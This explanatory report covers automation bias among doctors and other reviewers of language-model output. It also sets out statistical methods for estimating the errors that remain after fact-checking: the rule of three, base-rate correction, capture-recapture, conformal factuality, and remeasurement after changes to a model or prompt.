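*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), earlier research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip checks most often when they have a lot to attend to at once.

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors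 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points.

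Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures show how strong the effect can be, but they don't measure how often it happens in practice, because few hospitals would use a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

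In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. This corrected 29 wrong estimates but made 38 right ones wrong, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good. Under time pressure, the pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

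The model in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists changed a right answer to a wrong one in 32 observations (0.6%), 12 of them because they adopted the model's error. They adopted about 10% of the model's errors this way, which caused little harm overall because the model made so few. A low overall rate of harm does not show that a reviewer would reject a rare but dangerous error by the model.

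Evidence from routine care is more reassuring but less direct. A randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. A program could not reliably distinguish notes by specialists who had used the chatbot from notes by those who had not. The specialists therefore probably didn't copy its assessments wholesale, but this comparison would not detect a doctor who occasionally accepted a false statement.

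None of these experiments tested lawyers or engineers. Most measured how well doctors make diagnoses with a model's help, not how well they check a finished text claim by claim. The fines for false citations show that lawyers also accept model output without checking it, but court decisions can't show how often.

### When a citation persuades a reviewer of something false

Showing evidence beside a claim can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered each question alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

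Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Their reactions to the model's advice resemble those of Huang's students, though the physicians were less discriminating:

| | Students in the first audit | Dermatology physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 32 of 40 (80%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 19 of 23 (83%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

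Physicians abandoned right answers more often when a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap.

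Physicians who had started with a wrong answer were also more likely to accept the model's right answer when a source seemed to support it (77% of cases) than when none did (34%). Removing citations would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. It is better to have the reviewer compare the claim with the exact passage in the source, as in the six steps for checking a citation.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists either no advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. A diagnosis with little or no explanation did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy, but one with step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 percentage points. Part of that gain may have come from more accurate diagnoses by GPT-4, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step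 by step and in 75% when it did not.

Explanations can leave people worse off if they lack the expertise to check them. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one from a language model. Experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong advice much better in a separate, harder task. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the published study, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than those physicians did.

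### Judging first, or seeing the model's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some made their own diagnosis first, while others saw the suggestion from the start. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 70 doctors worked on difficult cases with a customized version of GPT-4, found no such penalty. The doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, although doctors who saw the model's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

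These results are compatible. The model in Everett's trial scored about as well alone as the doctors did with its help, so seeing its opinion early usually helped. Because the model was mostly accurate, there were few chances to measure the harm from a wrong suggestion, which is the main concern when a reviewer is looking for errors. Order also had little effect on time. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the model went first and 688 when the doctor did.

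Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctor's answer influenced the model's analysis, even though the model had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering that answer. An automated checker should therefore receive the claim without the reviewer's opinion.

Another option is to warn the reviewer when the advice looks doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both warnings, the trial can't separate the two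 effects. The traffic light may also work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, because different models often make the same mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake could make it more convincing.

### A review procedure

A model's claim already suggests an answer to anyone checking it, so hiding a checker's verdict is not enough to get an independent judgment. At levels 3 and 4, the organizer can turn the claim into a question. For the apixaban answer, the organizer would ask the reviewer "When does apixaban need a lower dose in atrial fibrillation?" The reviewer would answer from the drug label before reading the model's rule about creatinine clearance.

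The full procedure has seven steps. No study has tested all of them together, and the evidence for some is thin.

1. Match the reviewer to the exact subject. Ask what they have worked on recently, not just what their profession is. The support for this comes from Huang's early trial, which was informal.
2. Get a first judgment before the reviewer sees the model's claim or a checker's verdict. This is worth the effort mainly for the gravest claims. Xu and colleagues tested the order directly, though with diagnoses.
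3. Then show the claim, the checker's verdict and the source passage side by side. Huang's audits tested a similar combination of verdict and evidence, and the results from Chanda and colleagues show why a citation that merely looks relevant is not enough.
4. Hide known-answer claims in the batch, including true ones, so that a reviewer who rejects everything also does badly. Huang and colleagues used them to measure reviewers, and the results can also help to estimate how many real errors get through. Nobody has shown that the hidden claims themselves make reviewers more careful.
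5. Keep sessions short and put the gravest claims first. In Huang's early trial, reviewers' attention faded over long sessions, but no study here established a safe limit. Until one does, an organization can compare its reviewers' results on known-answer claims from early and late in a session.
6. For level 4 claims, and for level 3 claims where the evidence is unclear, add a second qualified reviewer who can't see the first one's verdict. The early trial showed how easily second reviewers defer, but did not test whether hiding the first verdict prevents it. Huang and colleagues did test a rule that changed a verdict only if both a student and a program approved. It raised accuracy slightly in one round and lowered it slightly in the next.
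7. Record a reason for every pass. The reason should quote the passage that supports the claim and explain why it applies to this case. Huang's students gave reasons for their verdicts, but the study did not measure the effect of writing them down. The disputes over ExpertQA show how hard it is to review a verdict that has no reason attached.

Reviewers also need to look at some claims on which the first reviewer and the automated checker agree, because both may have accepted the same error.

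These steps do not cover omissions, so the reviewer also needs a list of what the answer should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, it warns that omissions may be especially hard to find.

The procedure would take two reviewers a combined 4 to 21 hours for an answer with 25 grave claims, if each reviewer spends 5 to 25 minutes per claim. An expert might be able to write the answer from primary sources in less time.

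## Estimating the errors that remain

Programs and experts both miss errors, so some of the claims they pass will be wrong. An organization can estimate how many if it knows how often its checker errs and how many errors the text contained before checking. The most accurate checker that Huang and colleagues tested was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. About 7% of the claims it passed would be unsupported if 27% of the claims in the text were unsupported before checking, and about 1% would be if the initial share were 5%.

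### Working out the residual error

The residual error depends on three shares:

- *b*, the base rate
- *c*, the share of wrong claims that the checker catches
- *p*, the share of correct claims that it passes

residual error = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]

The top of the fraction is the wrong claims that pass, and the bottom is all the claims that pass.

For DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5, Huang and colleagues report that *p* is about 92%, but *c* has to be calculated. Of the 501 test claims that were not planted errors, about 135 (27%) lacked support. Adding the 120 planted errors gives about 255 unsupported claims and leaves 366 supported ones. The program passed 336 of the supported claims. Since 87.9% of the claims it passed were supported, it passed about 382 in total, including 46 unsupported ones. It therefore caught about 82% of the 255 unsupported claims. The earlier comparison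 of checkers used the program's published accuracy instead, which gives 80%. The two results differ because the published figures are not exactly consistent.

The table applies the 82% and 92% to 1,000 claims.

| Base rate | Wrong claims passed | Correct claims passed | Residual error | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 49 | 672 | 6.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 9 | 874 | 1.0% | 35% |
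| 1% | 2 | 911 | 0.2% | 9% |

The checker performs equally well in all three rows. The residual error falls because the text had fewer errors to start with. A company that advertises "99% of passed claims are correct" may therefore just have tested its checker on good text. The last column gets worse for the same reason. At a base rate of 5%, about two flags in three are false alarms, and reviewers may start to dismiss flags.

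For any text, this checker divides the odds of error (wrong claims divided by correct ones) by the same factor, *p* / (1 − *c*), which is about 5. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.1% requires dividing the odds by about 53. To do that, a checker that passes 92% of correct claims would have to catch more than 98% of wrong ones.

The 82% figure is uncertain because it combines planted errors with errors the models made on their own. If DeepFact-Eval caught every planted error, it caught only about 66% of the models' own errors, and the residual error at a 27% base rate would be about 12%. If the planted errors were harder to spot than the models' own, the residual error would be below 7%. "Unsupported" also includes claims that the evidence does not settle, so the share of passed claims that are false may be below 7%.

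### Finding the base rate

Huang and colleagues favored important and doubtful claims when sampling, so the 27% is not the error rate of a typical research report. In an example they give, 40% of the sampled claims come from the highest of five importance levels and none from the lowest.

Checking doubtful claims at a higher rate is a sensible use of expert time, but an estimate for the whole text has to correct for it. Suppose a report has 300 claims, and a quick check flags 60 of them as doubtful. A reviewer checks 30 of the flagged claims and finds 15 wrong, then checks 30 of the others and finds 1 wrong. In the sample, 16 of 60 claims are wrong, or 27%. Applying each group's error rate to the whole group gives an estimated 30 wrong claims among the 60 flagged and 8 among the other 240, for a total of 38 out of 300, or 13%.

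The base rate can also be estimated from the share of claims that an automated checker flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *f* is the share of claims flagged, then:

*b* = (*f* + *p* − 1) / (*c* + *p* − 1)

If DeepFact-Eval flags 11.7% of the claims in a report, the estimated share of claims that are wrong is (0.117 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.92 − 1), or 5%. Counting every flag as an error would more than double that estimate.

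The estimate depends on accurate measurements of *c* and *p*. If an organization measured them on 100 wrong and 100 correct claims with known answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give the 5% estimate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of new claims. The true rate could then be anywhere from close to zero to 12%. Testing 1,000 correct claims would narrow the margin to about 2 points. Testing more wrong claims would hardly help, because nearly all the claims in good text are correct and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten claims of each kind and using the results to decide how many more of each to test.

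### From claims to whole documents

People usually rely on a whole document, so even a residual error rate of 1% per claim can be too high. If a report has 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that it contains no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At a residual error rate of 7%, the chance is less than one in 1,000. For a 95% chance of an error-free report, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 2,000 claims.

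When errors cluster, more reports have no errors, but the average number of errors per report stays the same. At an error rate of 1% per claim, a 100-claim report contains one error on average. If errors came in groups of three, about 72% of reports would have no errors, but each of the others would have at least three.

A fact-checker can limit the calculation to the claims that could cause serious harm. If 10 of the 100 claims are of this kind and are as accurate as the rest, the chance that all 10 are correct is 90%. But dosing rules and legal exceptions may well be wrong more often than background facts, so it is safer to measure their error rate separately.

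### How many claims to check at random

A more direct way to measure the residual error is to recheck a random sample of passed claims more carefully. This requires no estimate of *b*, *c* or *p*.

If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So if a careful reviewer finds no errors in *n* claims, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley. For example, a surgeon whose first 30 operations with a new technique had no complications can conclude only that the complication rate is probably below 10%.

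Making the target ten times stricter requires ten times as many checks. The table uses the expert times reported earlier: 5 minutes to compare a claim with a cited paper and 25 minutes to judge a claim against the research literature.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no errors found | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 300 | 25 | 125 |
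| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

The limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* if the reviewer finds one error, and to about 6.3/*n* if the reviewer finds two. Correcting those errors does not lower the limit, because the sample represents all the claims that nobody rechecked.

The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *s* of them, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). Huang's students, working alone, caught between 53% and 72% of the planted errors. If reviewers like them found no errors in 300 checks, the upper limit would be between 1.4% and 1.9%, rather than 1%.

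The claims should also come from many documents. Claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so Huang and colleagues treated each report as a single unit when they calculated margins of error. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims from each document and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 claims from each of 15 reports and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims give only about as much precision as 103 independent ones.

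The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate, which is higher than the best estimate. After 300 clean checks, the limit is 1%. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate is 1/302, or 0.33%. Another common starting assumption gives half that. Under either assumption, a manager who entered 1% in the cost formula for checking would overestimate the expected loss at least threefold. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can backfire in later decisions. They recommend using whatever is already known, such as error rates from similar work.

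### Why testing cannot show very low error rates

Software engineers encountered the same limit decades ago. Safety-critical equipment on airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software meets such a target.

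Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all we know about a program is that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to test the program for a billion hours without seeing it fail, which would take about 114,000 years.

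If every error rate seemed equally likely at first, and a check of 300 claims then found no errors, the chance that a new report with 100 claims has no errors is 75% (301/401). The chance that the next 300 claims are all correct is only about 50%.

Other kinds of evidence help less than people tend to assume. A team's record of ten successes in ten projects implies only a 92% chance that its method will succeed on the next one, by the formula (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger conclusion, but according to Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, it is still not strong enough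 for the strictest targets.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) objects to readers who took earlier work on the subject to set a fixed numerical limit. How much dependability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheap computing has made far longer tests possible, but more of the doubt is then about whether the program that marks the results is correct. Automated fact-checking has the same problem. A model can check a million claims quickly, but if it consistently accepts a certain false dosing rule, its verdicts will not reveal the error.

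A hospital therefore can't show by sampling that its dosing table has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error. At level 4 of the checking scheme, having qualified people work out the answer independently is a more practical safeguard.

### Known-answer claims

An organization can measure *c* with false known-answer claims and *p* with true ones.

Suppose a checker catches 41 of 50 planted errors. The estimate of *c* is 82%, but with only 50 claims, the true share could be from about 69% to 90%. At a 5% base rate, the estimated residual error would be 1.0%, but the true figure could be from about 0.6% to 1.7%.

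Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors remain in a document. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%. If they also find 12 real errors, the document probably had about 15 (12 / 0.8), so about 3 are left. The organizer has to remove all the planted errors before anyone uses the text.

The estimate is only useful if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on a list of mistakes they had seen AI research agents make. A legal or medical team could build a similar list from its own corrected drafts. Swapping "at least" for "more than" in a dosing rule tests a reviewer better than changing the drug's name to something absurd.

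A team can't deliberately plant an error that all its members believe to be true. If the organizers and reviewers all wrongly thought that apixaban needed a lower dose only when creatinine clearance was below 30 mL/min, the organizers might even include that rule in the batch as a correct claim, and the reviewers would get a better score for passing it.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of unseen errors without planting any. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. The 15 errors on the second list are then about half of the total:

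total errors = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If 12 errors were on both lists, the estimate would be 25 errors in total, 2 of them unseen. If 8 were on both, it would be about 38 in total, 10 or 11 of them unseen.

The method assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, obvious errors tend to be on both lists and subtle ones on neither, so the estimate is usually too low. If the text contained another 30 errors that neither reviewer had the knowledge to recognize, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 5 unseen errors, but the true number would be 35. The estimate is too high if the reviewers look for different things, for example if one concentrates on the law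 and the other on the arithmetic, because their lists then barely overlap.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with programs written by separate teams for the same task. In experiments, combining such programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently. Even when the teams have no contact, one program's failure suggests that the input is difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

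A person and a program may share fewer mistakes than two people do. In the first round of Huang's study, the students misjudged 56 of the 143 known-answer claims, and the program misjudged 39, including 16 that the students also misjudged. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about 15. This is one small set of mostly planted errors, so it doesn't show that people and programs always make different mistakes.

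### Deleting claims to meet a target

The methods above estimate the error rate of text that has already been checked. *Conformal factuality* starts from a target and deletes doubtful claims until the text should meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose *α*, the largest acceptable share of answers that contain an error, such as 20%.
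2. Collect a model's answers to *n* typical questions. Split them into claims and give each claim a confidence score, for example its agreement across repeated samples. Have people mark each claim as right or wrong. These answers are the calibration set.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims above it.
4. Sort the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and pick the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
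5. In every new answer, delete the claims that do not score above that threshold, then rewrite the rest as continuous text.

For step 3, suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the one scored 0.60 is wrong. A threshold of 0.60 keeps three correct claims but deletes the correct claim scored 0.30 along with the wrong one.

With 50 calibration answers and an *α* of 20%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the method applies the 41st threshold to all new answers. If a new question resembles the 50 old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places in the order. The chance that it falls in the first 41 is 41/51, or just over 80%. The method therefore guarantees that at least 80% of new answers will contain no wrong claims. This guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, but poor scores cause the method to remove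 more correct text.

The guarantee is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so the share of fully correct answers may fall below 80% on a difficult topic or with an unlucky calibration set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, this share typically varied by about 9 percentage points. The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the target can be. With 50 answers, the method can guarantee at most 98%. A guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 answers, so stricter targets again require proportionally more expert work.

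Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 and labeled the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. In biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no wrong claims from about 25% to about 80%, but it removed roughly half of the claims. For general questions from Google users, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about 10% of the claims.

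Deleting claims can make a text more dangerous. If the warning about itraconazole in an answer about apixaban had a low score, the filter would delete the warning and leave the dose. The answer would still count as fully correct because the guarantee doesn't cover omissions, and so would an answer with every claim deleted.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets produced many empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had reference texts. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. Small programs that test whether the reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

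Later methods try to keep more of the text. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) reports that, in tests on medical questions, about 70% of the claims could be kept by varying the strength of the guarantee from answer to answer. When the model was less reliable, a doctor would see a fuller answer with a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses step-by-step reasoning, where deleting one step can leave a later one without a basis. Its method requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct.

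*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) replaces deletion with a way of generating answers that favors those whose claims have high scores. The method met the chosen target and gave more useful answers than filtering, especially when claims depended heavily on one another.

### When to measure again

All of these estimates assume that new text resembles the text used for measurement. Chen and colleagues tested a conformal guarantee in cases where this assumption fails. When they set the threshold with GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the correct claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back up to the target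 but left many more answers empty.

A checker's error rates can depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge answers to biology and mathematics questions, and scored each judge on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 when judging answers from Gemma 3. The other judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar gap, at 0.38 and 0.09, so leniency toward a related model can't fully explain the difference. On mathematics, Gemma 4's scores were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64.

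Using one model's calibration to correct the results for both can therefore mislead. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it led to a confident conclusion that the more accurate model was worse. A company that switches to a new model but keeps its old values of *c* and *p* could likewise wrongly conclude that the switch had reduced its errors.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) reports that confidence scores behaved differently across document types when researchers moved from patient records to drug labels and radiology reports. They had not seen this in their earlier work on patient records alone.

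The table lists common changes and what to measure again after each.

| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| The model or prompt that writes the text | The base rate, and the checker's error rates on the new text |
| The checker, its prompt or the reviewers | The share of errors caught and the share of correct claims passed |
| The subject, the type of document or the kind of question | All three |
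| A source, such as a new edition of a drug label | The answers to the known-answer claims, then all three |

Asgari and colleagues found in their study of clinical notes that error rates can depend heavily on the prompt. Prompts are easy to overlook because changing one seems minor.

Hiding a few claims with known answers in every batch can help detect changes that happen without notice, such as a supplier updating the model behind its service. Suppose a checker normally catches 82% of planted errors. If it catches 12 or fewer out of 20, its performance has probably declined, because at its usual rate this would happen only about 2% of the time. A smaller decline would take several batches to detect.

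The verdicts in a test set also need rechecking. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts review their test set again whenever corrections prompted by automated checkers have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. Without that review, the verdicts could gradually come to reflect the checkers' mistakes.
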